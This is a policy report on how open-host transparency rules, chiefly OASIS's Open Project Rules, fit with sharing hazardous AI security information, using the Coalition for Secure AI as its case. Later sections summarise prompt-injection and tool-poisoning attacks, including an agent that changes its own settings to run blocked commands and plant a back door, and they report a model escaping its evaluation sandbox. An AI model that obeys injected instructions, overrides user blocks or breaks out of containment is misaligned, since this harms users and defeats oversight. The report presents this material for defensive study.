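# Open-source foundation transparency rules and hazardous information about frontier AI

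## Why open hosting and hazardous information conflict

An open-source foundation, such as the Linux Foundation or the Apache Software Foundation, is a non-profit organisation that acts as the legal owner of jointly built software. Some standards bodies do much the same for technical specifications. This report calls all of these organisations open hosts. They also provide joint projects with tools and rules on public access. Several industry coalitions on AI security, including the Coalition for Secure AI, are based at open hosts, so anyone can read most of their work.

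AI developers also hold information that could do harm if made public, such as unfixed flaws, methods of misuse, or evidence that a model could help someone build a weapon. Companies have set up closed forums to exchange such information, such as the Frontier Model Forum, which restrict discussion to admitted members under a confidentiality agreement. Whether a coalition on an open host could do some of this confidential work itself depends on why hosts require openness and what kind of information must be kept secret.

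### What a foundation does for competing companies

Companies that fight over customers often need the same underlying software. If one of them owns it, the others have good reason to stay away. Hunter and Walli, in *The Rise and Evolution of the Open Source Software Foundation*, give the database MySQL as the cautionary case. The company behind it required outside contributors to sign over their copyright; Sun Microsystems bought the company, Oracle bought Sun, and worried developers took copies of the code and started rival projects. A foundation removes that worry because it sells no product based on the code. It also runs the accounts, supplies or vets the project's tools, and draws some legal claims away from the members. (Hunter and Walli both worked for a foundation, so they are not neutral about the merits, but the mechanics are uncontroversial.)

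Three of the tools matter here. A public repository is an online store of a project's files and a record of every change to them, including who made it and when. Anyone can read and copy it, but only maintainers, who decide what goes into the project, can alter it. To propose a change, a contributor opens a "pull request", which is normally public as soon as it is opened. An archived mailing list is an email discussion whose messages are all posted to a web page and kept there. An open specification is a document of technical rules, such as those for a file format or protocol, that anyone may read and implement.

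The Linux Foundation uses "open source" for technology whose development process and results are both public. If a group debated in private and then posted a finished document, only the results would be public.

### Reasons for working in public

Transparency rules exist partly for fairness. Rivals will contribute to a shared project if none of them sees more than the others, and outsiders will trust it if it is open to them. A public record also has legal uses. A company that builds a product on shared code needs to know who wrote each part and under what licence, and Hunter and Walli list version histories, issue trackers and email archives among the ways to trace this.

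Meetings between competitors also raise antitrust suspicion. The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy* bars members from discussing prices, bids, market shares or the design and launch dates of individual products, and requires them to keep to agendas and circulate minutes to all participants. Working groups that write technical requirements must post drafts on the website and consider comments from non-members. Participants may not put confidential information into that process, except as the foundation's other policies permit. Non-members must also be able to get whatever members receive, on reasonable terms, if going without it would put them at a significant economic or competitive disadvantage. That rule could well cover early warning of an unfixed security flaw.

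Linux Foundation Europe's *Antitrust Policy* treats publishing results as a defence under competition law. It describes publicly available results as a contribution to technical progress that gives everyone a fair share of the benefit, in wording close to the European Union's exemption for agreements between rivals. A group that publishes nothing would need a different argument. That does not make private discussion of security unlawful, but public work is easier to defend.

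The last reason is export control. The United States restricts the export of technology and software through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The Linux Foundation's *US Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* explains that releasing technology to someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident counts as an export, even if that person is in the United States. A closed meeting of engineers from several countries can therefore fall under the rules.

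Publication takes most material out of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, unclassified technology or software is "published", and so outside the EAR, once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on an open website is enough, as is distributing it without limits at a conference open to the interested public, or sending a manuscript to a journal's reviewers with the intention that it will become public if accepted.

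The exclusion has limits:

- It covers only unclassified material.
- Published encryption software in one control category, 5D002, stays under the EAR unless the corresponding source code meets separate conditions.
- Files for producing a firearm or its frame or receiver stay under the EAR if someone posts them online ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer.
- Other departments run their own controls on arms, nuclear technology and sanctioned countries, and, as BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* makes clear, these continue separately.

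Section 734.7 has no general test of whether publication is safe. The firearm files are the clearest case in which the drafters treated online posting itself as the danger. For everything else, the rule gives projects an incentive to publish. The Linux Foundation's *Best Practices for Open Collaboration Communities* accordingly advises projects to keep technical conversations public, because a private exchange of technical information may not qualify as "publicly available".

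The law does not forbid an open host from running a private channel, though a private channel needs a lawyer's attention and a public one mostly doesn't. An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, and information that does not meet the regulations' definition of "technology" (presumably including the names of a group of attackers) falls outside them. Since a rule of July 2024, non-public exchanges made for a standard intended for publication are exempt, provided that the technology falls into certain permitted categories. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* interprets this exemption as including disclosures about security vulnerabilities.

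### What makes information hazardous

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the standard vocabulary for discussing information that can cause harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This definition is very broad, and Bostrom's examples range from weapon designs to film spoilers. This report uses "hazardous information" more narrowly, to mean true information that could help someone cause serious harm if it became public.

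Bostrom distinguishes information hazards by the form in which the information is conveyed. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general principle, or the mere knowledge that something is possible, from which a capable reader can work out the details. An attention hazard can arise even when the facts are already public, because an adversary must search among countless ways to do harm, and an expert who points to the most promising one shortens that search. An open host could therefore create a danger by running a public mailing list on which specialists rank the worst weaknesses of AI systems, even if the list revealed no secrets.

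Bostrom acknowledges that secrecy also has drawbacks. Clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to its value, and restrictions on information have often served the insiders who run them. He leaves open whether secrecy or openness should generally prevail. I think this is right, because the answer varies so much with the kind of information.

### A flaw, an attacker's method and a weapon

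AI developers have three main kinds of hazardous information to exchange. Vulnerabilities are flaws in software or in a model's safeguards that an attacker can exploit. Misuse intelligence is information about who is trying to abuse AI systems and how. Dangerous capabilities are things a model can do that could enable large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

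Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough to find a security exploit*, describes fixing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, a web library for the programming language OCaml. This type of bug lets a crafted request reach files outside the folder a server is meant to expose. Minutes after Madhavapeddy opened the public pull request with the fix, probes for exactly that pattern appeared in the logs of Madhavapeddy's own live server. Publishing the fix seems to have alerted attackers to the flaw. But once a user installed the repaired version, knowledge of the old bug was useless against that user, however far it had spread.

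Those server logs are also a small example of misuse intelligence, since they show that someone was looking for the flaw and how. An AI developer might similarly find a cluster of accounts that splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Other developers who learn of the pattern can block it, but publishing it would also show the people behind the accounts what to change and teach imitators the method. No patch resolves this problem, though the information becomes outdated as attackers change their methods.

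Weapons knowledge is different again, and one case from biology involved both a flaw that people could patch, much like one in a web server, and knowledge that they couldn't. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for dangerous sequences. Researchers at Microsoft used open-source AI design tools to redesign toxins, in computer simulation only, and found that most of the new versions might slip past the screening. According to Microsoft's *researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, the team worked discreetly for ten months and distributed a patch to DNA synthesis companies around the world. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, reports that the patch greatly improved detection.

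Yet the researchers did not then release everything. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system of tiered access to the data and code, which the biosecurity non-profit IBBIS helps run. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and an expert committee reviews the request. Access is restricted because a better screening program can't stop someone from making a toxin without placing a screened order. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of the overlap between computing and biology, points out that nobody can "patch" a biological agent after its release, or easily patch the people, animals and crops susceptible to it.

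Biology arguably has its own patches, but they are slower than software patches and only partial. *The time window before biological AI spreads* lists some candidates, including updates to synthesis screening, validated diagnostics and work on countermeasures, and argues that a period of secrecy is worth having only if people use it to get such things done. That seems right, but none of these defences makes the underlying knowledge harmless the way installing an update removes a bug.

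In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) considered whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. They said the answer depends partly on whether adequate defences are possible and whether others would discover the knowledge independently. Disclosing software flaws often favours defenders, but they warned that AI researchers had adopted this conclusion from computer security without checking that it holds for AI research, where it may not.

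### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

Software security has a settled way of handling secrets that expire. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, and publication follows after a fix or an agreed date. The period of silence is the embargo. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* sets out the procedure, which in outline goes like this:

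1. The finder writes to a small team of trusted people (three to seven in a larger project), who acknowledge the report within a day or two.
2. The team checks that the flaw is real and agrees on an embargo with the finder.
3. The team writes and tests the patch in private, because an observant attacker could learn of the flaw from a public test.
4. If other companies run the software on behalf of many users, the team may warn them under the embargo, between one and thirty working days ahead.
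5. The team releases the patch and publishes the flaw on the same day.

Each day of an embargo gives attackers more time to find the flaw while users are unaware of it, and anyone else told about it could leak it. When the embargo ends, attackers who had missed the flaw learn about it too. Deadlines exist because, without them, many suppliers left flaws unfixed. According to OpenSSF, the longest default in common use is 90 days, while the coordination centre CERT/CC uses 45 and a private list for Linux distributors allows at most 14.

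Those numbers are falling. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, would drop the 30 extra days it used to allow for patches to reach users, and would cut its 90-day limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. AI models have made it more likely that several parties find the same bug, and attackers can now work back from a patch to an attack almost at once. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) set a window of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, goes further in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* and argues that embargoes matter much less now that attackers can ask a model of their own. Silvanovich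 still sees some short-term benefit in delay while suppliers learn to work faster.

Open hosting therefore conflicts only mildly with keeping vulnerabilities secret, and the conflict is shrinking. The Linux Foundation, which includes OpenSSF, advises projects to consider making their security exchanges public once fixes are available. An open host can accommodate a secret that lasts 30 days much more easily than one with no end date, which is the kind that dangerous capabilities produce. Independent rediscovery by AI models also weakens the case for keeping information about dangerous capabilities secret, but publishing it does less good than publishing vulnerabilities, because defenders have no update to install.

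### Two hypotheses

Suppose coalitions on open hosts turn out to work mostly on low-hazard topics, such as signing model files, where full public discussion gives attackers little help. This pattern would have two possible explanations.

The first explanation is that the hosts' rules keep hazardous work out. If so, the rules should contain real prohibitions, with no usable exception for confidential material, and there should be signs that members wanted to do sensitive work but ran into those prohibitions. Hosts with looser rules should also attract more sensitive work.

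The second hypothesis is that founders choose open hosts for work that was already safe to publish. The founding documents would then list low-hazard topics before the host's rules had any effect, and the same companies would take their sensitive work to a closed forum even if the open host allowed them a private channel. Both hypotheses could be true of the same coalition, but they imply different remedies. A host could write an exception if its rules are the obstacle, but founders who had already sorted the work by hazard would not use it.

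## What the OASIS Open Project Rules require to be public

OASIS is a non-profit standards body that also hosts open-source work. Companies and individuals develop code and specifications together in its Open Projects programme, which includes the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). CoSAI has to follow OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022), so if an open host's rules do keep hazardous information out of a coalition, the prohibition should appear in that document.

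OASIS's board approved these Rules on 14 June 2022, and they appear to be still in force. OASIS's policy index, *Policies & Guidelines*, still listed them in April 2026, and their title carries no date, unlike those of superseded versions such as OASIS's *Open Project Rules (29 June 2021)* (2021). Under section 18, any new version would bind existing projects as soon as the board adopted it, but OASIS could not alter the licence agreements that contributors had already signed.

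### Public tools and nowhere else

Section 9.1 requires a project to keep its contributions, comments, decisions and records of discussion on tools that OASIS has designated or authorised, and states that "All Project Tools shall be publicly visible". Together, these requirements leave a project nowhere to write something down in confidence. With only one of them, it could easily hold sensitive conversations in a private chat or ask OASIS for a locked tool. The section also bars official business and technical discussion on any other system, and requires a public archive of every mailing list and discussion thread.

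Under section 8.3, each project has at least one official mailing list, which anyone may join. According to OASIS's *Open Projects Handbook*, anyone can read a project's files without logging in. Anyone with an account on GitHub, the website where the projects keep their repositories, can comment or open an "issue", which is a post that reports a problem or suggests a change. Only people who want to submit substantive material must sign a Contributor License Agreement.

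The ban on outside systems applies to the project, and its members can still talk elsewhere on their own behalf. Two companies that both belong to CoSAI can exchange secrets under their own confidentiality agreement, as long as they are not doing the project's business. The Rules do not define where a project's "technical discussions" begin, so it is unclear whether five members could discuss a subject already on the project's agenda in a private call.

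CoSAI's practice is a little looser than the text of the rules. In its governance document, CoSAI (2024) commits its workstreams (topic groups) to public repositories and public list archives, but it also mentions Slack chat channels. CoSAI's *Onboarding information for new Workstream members* describes a Google Drive for draft documents that people can access once they join a workstream. People outside the workstream therefore can't read those drafts, which is hard to reconcile with section 9.1. OASIS may regard the folder as public enough because anyone can ask to join. That openness would also make it a poor place to keep secrets, since CoSAI describes no vetting of readers and no duty to keep the drafts confidential.

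### Deletion and licences

Section 7.2 forbids anyone from deleting contributed information or pull requests from a project's repository. Section 9.2 repeats the ban for maintainers and "any other party". Maintainers may mark material as superseded, but the original must stay available in the repository's history. OASIS promises never to obstruct access, and section 9.3 keeps repositories open after a project closes.

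The one relevant exception is that OASIS need not keep material that the law requires it to remove from publication. A court order would presumably meet that test, but danger alone would not unless a statute made publishing the material illegal.

Email has a different exception. OASIS's *Mailing List Guidelines and Procedures* warns users that their messages will stay public permanently, and allows removal or editing only for "extreme need arising from legal threats or risk to physical safety". Staff and management decide each request. The drafters probably had a threatened individual in mind, but the wording would also cover instructions for making a pathogen. A dangerous paragraph is therefore easier to remove from an email archive than from a repository. However, OASIS can remove only its own copy. Subscribers still have the message in their inboxes, and outside archives may have kept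 it.

Section 15 requires each repository to have an open licence, chosen from a list that includes the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons Attribution licences. Anyone may use the contents on the licence's terms, and section 17.1 extends this to every issue and comment. A company that posts a document to an open project therefore gives up the power it would usually have after an accidental leak, as copyright owner, to demand that websites take the copies down. Section 7.2 cites the open licences as one reason for the ban on deletion.

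### Meetings that nobody records

The Rules are less strict about meetings. Under section 10.2, the chairs of a project's governing board and technical steering committee must schedule meetings in advance through OASIS's tools, should admit as many contributors as practical, and must publish a note of the outcomes. The general public has no right to attend, though anyone can become a contributor by signing the licence agreement. If the chairs exclude a contributor or board member, that person may appeal to OASIS's administrator. The Rules do not ban closed meetings outright, so a closed meeting would presumably be valid if nobody objected.

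The Rules do not require anyone to record a meeting or write down what people said. The *Committee Operations Process* (OASIS, 2022), which sets out general provisions for all OASIS committees, requires only that minutes note attendance and any actions taken. An unrecorded discussion followed by a two-line note therefore satisfies both documents. This is the closest the Rules come to allowing a confidential channel for ordinary business.

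If a meeting is recorded, section 9.1 covers the recording, because it applies to "any other records of discussions". CoSAI's governance document provides for recordings of steering committee meetings for members whose time zones make attendance difficult, but does not mention publishing them. On a strict reading of section 9.1, anyone should be able to watch them. OASIS may well take a more relaxed view, since a strict reading of section 10.2 also causes problems. OASIS's *Open Projects Program* lists chat and video meetings among the tools it supplies, and if every tool had to be publicly visible, the public would have to be able to watch every video call, which section 10.2 plainly does not require.

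### A scope that can only shrink

Every project starts with a charter that includes a binding scope of work. Under section 5.6, the governing board can amend the scope to remove an ambiguity or to narrow it, but never to widen it. Even narrowing the scope requires a "Special Majority Vote", which OASIS (2020) defines as at least two-thirds of all eligible voters in favour and no more than a quarter against. Other parts of the charter can change with the support of more than half the eligible voters, as long as any new deliverables fall within the scope.

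The restriction probably dates from a set of amendments headed "Scope" in OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2021), and is likely meant to protect patents. Under section 15.3, board members promise not to enforce certain patents against people who implement the project's specifications, and the charter's scope limits that promise. If a majority could widen the scope later, it could enlarge a commitment that other companies had already made.

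Under section 2.1, a project's scope limits what the board can approve on the standards track, the formal route to becoming an OASIS standard, but does not stop contributors from discussing other subjects. Section 12.1 also lets the board release any product made from repository contributions, "of any nature", so a paper on an out-of-scope subject may be permissible. But if the founders leave dangerous capabilities out of the charter, the project cannot later vote to write a standard on them, and someone would have to found a new project to do so.

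OASIS leaves that choice to the founders. According to the *Handbook*, OASIS places no limits on subject matter, so it would presumably accept a project on AI and biological weapons. It would expect the project to work in public.

### The Handbook's private discussions

The *Handbook* contains a sentence that seems to open a door. Section 5.4, on mailing lists, allows projects to request private discussions for GitHub teams "if needed", though it expects them to conduct business in public view. (A GitHub team is a named group of users within an organisation's account.)

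Where the *Handbook* conflicts with the Rules, the Rules should prevail. OASIS describes the *Handbook* as a supplement to the Rules, and its index of policies lists the Rules but not the *Handbook*. The *Handbook* is also unreliable on other points. It tells founders that they can refine the statement of purpose and scope throughout the project's life, but doesn't mention that the scope can only be narrowed. It lists seven available licences, while the Rules list nine. It reads as a guide for newcomers, and a project that relied on it to justify a secret technical forum would have a weak case.

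A team could reasonably use a private discussion for administrative matters, such as a complaint about someone's conduct or the draft of a press release. Even this arguably conflicts with the requirement that all tools be visible, but OASIS seems very unlikely to object. An ongoing exchange of findings about dangerous capabilities, however, would be both technical discussion and project business, and section 9.1 requires both to be in the open.

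It is unclear who grants a request under section 5.4, on what grounds, and whether the discussion ever becomes public. The feature the section refers to may also no longer exist. GitHub (2023) announced that it would retire its Team Discussions feature in favour of organisation-wide discussions. If OASIS meant that feature, the sentence is out of date. CoSAI might have a private repository that serves the same purpose, but outsiders could not tell from its GitHub page, which shows them only public repositories.

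### The exception for vulnerabilities

OASIS has written one clear exception to its transparency rules. The *Vulnerability Handling & Disclosure Policy* (OASIS, 2023), which its board approved in June 2023, allows the procedures for handling a flaw to temporarily suspend OASIS's other policies, "most notably those for transparency and public records of proceedings". While the policy was still a draft, OASIS (2020) told its advisory council that it would also need to apply to Open Projects, "In fact, more so".

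An Open Project's governing board takes responsibility for any report of a flaw in the project. It can meet in a closed "Executive Session", to which it must invite OASIS staff, and need not publish the minutes. For anything more than a minor flaw, OASIS sets up a private workspace, with private copies of the code if the response team needs them. Outside experts can take part directly only if they sign OASIS's membership agreement. OASIS must make information about the flaw public within 90 days, unless its executive director, the OASIS board or a legal authority orders otherwise. Ninety days is long compared with Anthropic's new deadlines, and OASIS could use these exceptions to keep a flaw secret indefinitely.

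The exception covers only flaws in OASIS's own work. The policy defines a vulnerability as an element of a specification or implementation that lets someone exploit an implementation in ways that violate its intended use. A lawyer could stretch that definition to cover a chatbot that helps with a pathogen, but a company's chatbot is not an OASIS work product. The companion *Vulnerability Handling & Disclosure Process* (OASIS, 2023) directs reports about outside products to their makers, even if the products implement an OASIS standard. The exception also excludes misuse intelligence, such as a list of abusive accounts, because it is not a flaw in a specification.

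OASIS therefore does prohibit confidential work, and the only firm exception does not cover dangerous capabilities. But the board that made this exception could make a wider one, and CoSAI's members could ask it to if they wanted a private channel. The Linux Foundation already runs a confidential programme alongside its open projects.

### A pathogen finding

Suppose an engineer at a CoSAI member company tests another firm's newly released model and finds that a certain line of questioning gets serious help with a dangerous pathogen. The engineer already meets other developers through CoSAI and wants them to check their own models.

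The quickest way to report a finding is to open an issue in a workstream's repository, where anyone can read it immediately. For this reason, GitHub advises people who contact maintainers about a bug through a public issue to leave out any information about the bug. A maintainer can close the issue to mark it as dealt with, but it stays readable. Deleting it would break sections 7.2 and 9.2 of the Rules unless the law required removal. A sensible maintainer might delete it anyway and defend the decision under the Rules later, but anyone who had already copied the text would have a licence to republish it.

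If the engineer emails the workstream's list instead, the message goes to every subscriber and into a public archive. The engineer could ask OASIS to remove it because of the risk to physical safety, and would have a strong case. But the guidelines set no deadline for a decision and require requesters to show an acute need "in satisfactory detail". Removing the message from the archive also would not delete the copies that subscribers have already received.

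Raising the matter aloud at a steering committee meeting is safer. Only the people present hear the details, and the public note might record only that two members will contact a developer about a safety report. If nobody recorded the meeting, there is nothing to withdraw. But any contributor might be on the call, and the Rules don't require participants to keep what they hear confidential. The chairs could not use an Executive Session, because the flaw isn't in OASIS's work. Even a bland note could create an attention hazard if it named the model.

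Months later, the workstream might decide to write a specification for testing models for this capability. Contributors could keep early drafts in CoSAI's shared folder, where only people who had joined the workstream could read them. They could not keep the final guidance private, even in a confidential annex, because section 13.4 allows guidance into a Project Specification only if someone has already contributed it to a repository. The governing board must give 14 days' notice before it considers approving a draft and another 14 days' notice before the ballot on the final specification, which needs a Special Majority Vote. OASIS then publishes the approved specification in its library. A later version could replace the text, but the original would remain in the repository. If the subject lay outside the charter's scope, the board could not approve the specification.

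The contributors would probably describe the general testing method and leave out the questions that got the model to comply. The finished specification would be useful and safe to publish, but someone who saw only that document might conclude that CoSAI had never been interested in anything more sensitive.

The engineer would do better to report directly to the company that makes the model. OASIS's vulnerability process would also send a report about an outside product to that product's maker. To warn several developers at once, the engineer's employer would need a closed forum.

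### A flaw in the project's own code

The same engineer might find an ordinary bug in software that CoSAI publishes, such as one that lets a malicious file run commands on a user's computer. According to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, anyone can report such a bug privately to the maintainers of a public repository if its owners or administrators have turned on private reporting.

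The report appears on the maintainers' list as needing triage. If they accept it, it becomes a draft security advisory, as GitHub's *Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers* (2022) describes. The engineer stays involved unless someone removes them, and can help write the fix in a "private fork", a copy of the code that the public can't see. Until the maintainers publish the advisory, only they, the engineer and anyone they bring in can read the details, and the maintainers can drop a mistaken report without making it public. They can publish the advisory once the fix is out.

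The 2023 policy lifts the transparency rules for this kind of work, so a draft can be hidden on an official tool even though this seems to contradict section 9.1. OASIS encourages people who find a flaw to use the project's own reporting process if it has one, and treats its central address, vulnerabilities@oasis-open.org, as a backup. Anyone who writes to that address must keep the flaw confidential for 45 days or until OASIS has resolved it. After 45 days, they may publish if OASIS has been unable or unwilling to give a timeline for disclosure.

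The engineer could submit the pathogen finding through the same private form. GitHub lets administrators require every report to carry a category from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, but the finding would fit none of them well. More importantly, CoSAI's maintainers could not fix another company's model, so no patch would end the embargo. OASIS's exception would not cover the report either, and the maintainers' best course would be to close the report and tell the engineer to contact the model's developer.

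## What the Coalition for Secure AI covers and leaves out

Several members of the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) develop the most capable AI models, so they hold hazardous information. Google's *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* describes a year of work to assemble the group before its launch in July 2024. The thirteen other founders included Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Cisco, IBM, NVIDIA and PayPal.

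OASIS Open (2024) named six founding premier sponsors: Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. Every sponsor has one vote on the governing board, which approves official publications. Premier and founding sponsors may also appoint a member of the technical steering committee. People who only want to do technical work pay nothing. Srinivasan and Rao (2026), in *Addressing What's Next in Securing Enterprise AI*, count more than 45 partner organisations. (Srinivasan works for Anthropic and Rao for IBM, and they chair the steering committee together, so theirs is an insiders' account.)

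### The July 2024 charter

CoSAI's founders complained that advice on securing AI was scattered and inconsistent. In its charter, CoSAI commits to developing best practices, tools and methods, and to creating "publicly-available resources" for developers whatever their experience or budget. Publication was therefore part of its purpose, regardless of what OASIS required. CoSAI releases documents and data under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, and code and models under the Apache licence.

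Members' internal work stays separate unless they donate it. Google donated data from its Secure AI Framework in September 2025. In February 2026, Cisco donated Project CodeGuard, a set of rules that steers AI coding tools towards safer code (OASIS Open, *Cisco Donates Project CodeGuard to Coalition for Secure AI*, 2026).

The charter set up three workstreams:

- The supply chain workstream would extend SLSA, a framework for recording how a piece of software was made, to AI models. A user could then check who trained a model and whether anyone had tampered with it since.
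- The defenders workstream would work out what organisations need to invest in as AI models get better at cyberattacks.
- The governance workstream would write a list of risks and controls, with a checklist and scorecard for companies to assess themselves.

CoSAI later added a fourth workstream, which covers AI agents. These systems carry out tasks with some independence, using tools such as a web browser or a company database.

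### Malware is out of scope, but defending against it is in

The charter covers security risks specific to AI systems, a scope it calls "broad by design". Its examples include model theft, poisoned training data, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. It also lists "scaled abuse prevention" without explaining it. The term probably means stopping people who misuse an AI service through large numbers of accounts or requests.

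The founders then said they did not envision covering misinformation, hallucinations, hateful or abusive content, bias, or "malware generation, phishing content generation or other topics in the domain of content safety". Content safety concerns what a model produces for its user, while the rest of the charter concerns attacks on the AI system itself.

The defenders workstream is hard to place on either side of that line. Under the charter, it is meant to "counter the offensive cybersecurity capabilities of current and potential AI models", which plainly include writing malware. The two passages can be reconciled if the workstream deals with the consequences of those capabilities and leaves the model's behaviour to others. On that reading, it could advise a hospital to install patches faster because AI has made flaws easier to find. It would have trouble justifying a standard test of whether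 a model will write ransomware, or a guide to training models to refuse. The charter says only that the project "does not envision" these topics, so contributors could still discuss them, but would have little basis for asking the coalition to spend time on them.

CoSAI has since shifted its focus further towards the consequences of AI use. Its GitHub page says the defenders workstream addresses the security impacts of AI use "by business applications, attackers, and defenders", so countering the models' own capabilities is no longer the stated task. In the same description, CoSAI still promises to scale investment with major offensive advances. The workstream's first main paper, CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), restates the excluded topics in an appendix and adds several more, including ethics, deep fakes and simply "safety".

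The charter therefore treats the three main kinds of hazardous information differently. Vulnerabilities in AI systems are clearly in scope. Misuse intelligence is at least partly in scope, if "scaled abuse prevention" means what it seems to. Dangerous capabilities are mostly out of scope. The founders excluded malware by name. They did not mention biological weapons, but a model's answers about pathogens would presumably count as content safety.

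### Publications to October 2026

CoSAI's publications are mostly instructions for organisations that build or use AI systems. The table classifies the main ones by how much their subject matter would help an attacker.

| Subject | Date | What it offers | Hazard when public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing defenders | July 2025 | Advice on staffing, monitoring and existing security frameworks | Low |
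| Model signing | September 2025 | A way to check that nobody has altered a model file | Very low |
| Incident response | October 2025 | Playbooks for attacks on AI systems | Low; attackers learn how defenders may react |
| Model Context Protocol security | January 2026, second version in September | A catalogue of threats and controls | Low to moderate; it describes methods of attack |
| Agent identity | April 2026 | Ways to control what an agent can access | Low |
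| Shared responsibility | May 2026 | A division of security duties between suppliers and customers | Very low |
| Sandboxing | August 2026 | The case for isolating agents from other systems | Low |
| Risk map | Continuing | A common list of risks and controls across data, infrastructure, models and applications | Low |

Model signing is the clearest low-hazard topic. Many AI models come in a file format called pickle, which can run code when someone loads the file. Srinivasan and Rao describe two malicious models that attackers uploaded to Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, in 2025. The attackers had deliberately corrupted the files, so a scanner produced errors instead of a warning, and the hidden code ran when a user loaded the model.

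CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) deals with part of this problem. The publisher attaches a digital signature, and the user's software checks it before loading the model. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) outlines three stages of adoption. An organisation first signs individual models, then links signatures to show which model came from which, and finally adds machine-readable statements that it can check against its own policies. A signature shows only that the file is unchanged, so a malicious publisher can still sign a malicious model. Publishing this guidance gives attackers almost no help, because a sound signature scheme does not depend on keeping the method secret.

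*Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* contains general guidance, though its workstream's task might have called for more sensitive material. Its examples are familiar incidents, such as Samsung engineers pasting company code into ChatGPT and researchers getting Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions in 2023. It advises security teams to watch for patterns in prompts that suggest someone is trying to copy a model, to slow access to a model under attack, and to keep the prompts and responses for investigators. It gives none of those patterns, which a closed forum might exchange. On attackers' use of AI, it reports that professionals expected AI-enabled threats "within 1-2 years" but cites no test of what any model could do.

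CoSAI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) comes closer to what an attacker would want to know. Anthropic developed the protocol with open-source programmers as a standard way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. The paper sorts 34 threats into twelve categories. One is "tool poisoning". An AI model decides how to use a tool partly by reading the tool's description, so an attacker who can alter the description can insert instructions that get the model to leak data. Someone new to the subject could learn from this where to look for weaknesses, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom described.

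That hazard seems small here, because the material was largely public already. The protocol's own specification warns that users should not trust descriptions from an unknown server. The three incidents that introduce the threat model all come with public accounts:

- A flaw at Asana, which makes software for managing projects, let data cross between customers and affected up to 1,000 businesses.
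- A WordPress plugin exposed more than 100,000 websites until its makers patched it in June 2025.
- Researchers showed that instructions hidden in a support ticket could make an AI coding tool reveal private database tables held with the company Supabase.

Srinivasan and Rao followed the same practice in their conference talk, which used three attacks from 2025. One relied on a flaw in the coding assistant Kilo Code that already had an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An attacker could put instructions in a project's documentation, and the assistant would read them, change its own settings to allow commands the user had blocked, and publish code with a back door.

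But Srinivasan and Rao also point out that every major AI coding tool shares this class of weakness, and that suppliers' individual patches do not fix the underlying problem. I think they are right to draw attention to it, even though attackers can still exploit it. When no supplier can fix the problem, users have to isolate the tools and limit their access, and there are far too many users to tell in confidence.

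None of these three works contains a vulnerability that CoSAI was the first to disclose, intelligence about a current group of attackers, or an original finding about a dangerous capability. The nearest thing to a capability finding is an episode that opens CoSAI's August 2026 post on sandboxing. It comes from Anthropic's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model broke out of the isolated environment where a researcher was evaluating it, and the researcher found out from an unexpected email. CoSAI was repeating what Anthropic had already chosen to publish in April.

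### Signs of a private channel

In June 2026, CoSAI's GitHub account had eleven public repositories. They held the four workstreams' papers, administrative documents, the risk map, Project CodeGuard, and a few tools and resources. The steering committee's repository holds its minutes and policies. Workstream leaders must also take minutes. Under the governance document, CoSAI expects anyone proposing a major change to announce it on the workstream's mailing list and allow at least seven working days for comments.

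Neither the charter nor the governance document sets up a confidential channel for technical findings. This is decent evidence that CoSAI has no formal channel, but it doesn't rule out an informal one. Outsiders couldn't see a private repository, and OASIS allows minutes brief enough to omit a sensitive conversation.

The most likely place for such a conversation is the Executive Steering Committee, which CoSAI's own descriptions of its governance leave out. OASIS Open's *OASIS Board of Directors Meeting Minutes 12 December 2024* (2025) record the first meeting of this committee, which consists of founding and premier sponsors. A small committee of large companies could talk more freely than an open workstream. But its membership suggests that it deals with strategy and money, and there is no sign that it exchanges vulnerabilities or capability findings.

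### Whether OASIS's rules explain the pattern

The founders wrote the exclusion of malware and content safety, and OASIS lets founders choose a project's subject. This counts against the idea that OASIS kept dangerous capabilities out, but doesn't rule it out. Google and its partners planned the coalition for a year and had chosen OASIS as host by the time they announced it. OASIS's rules may have influenced the coalition's scope before the project began, if the founders left out subjects they expected to be awkward under those rules.

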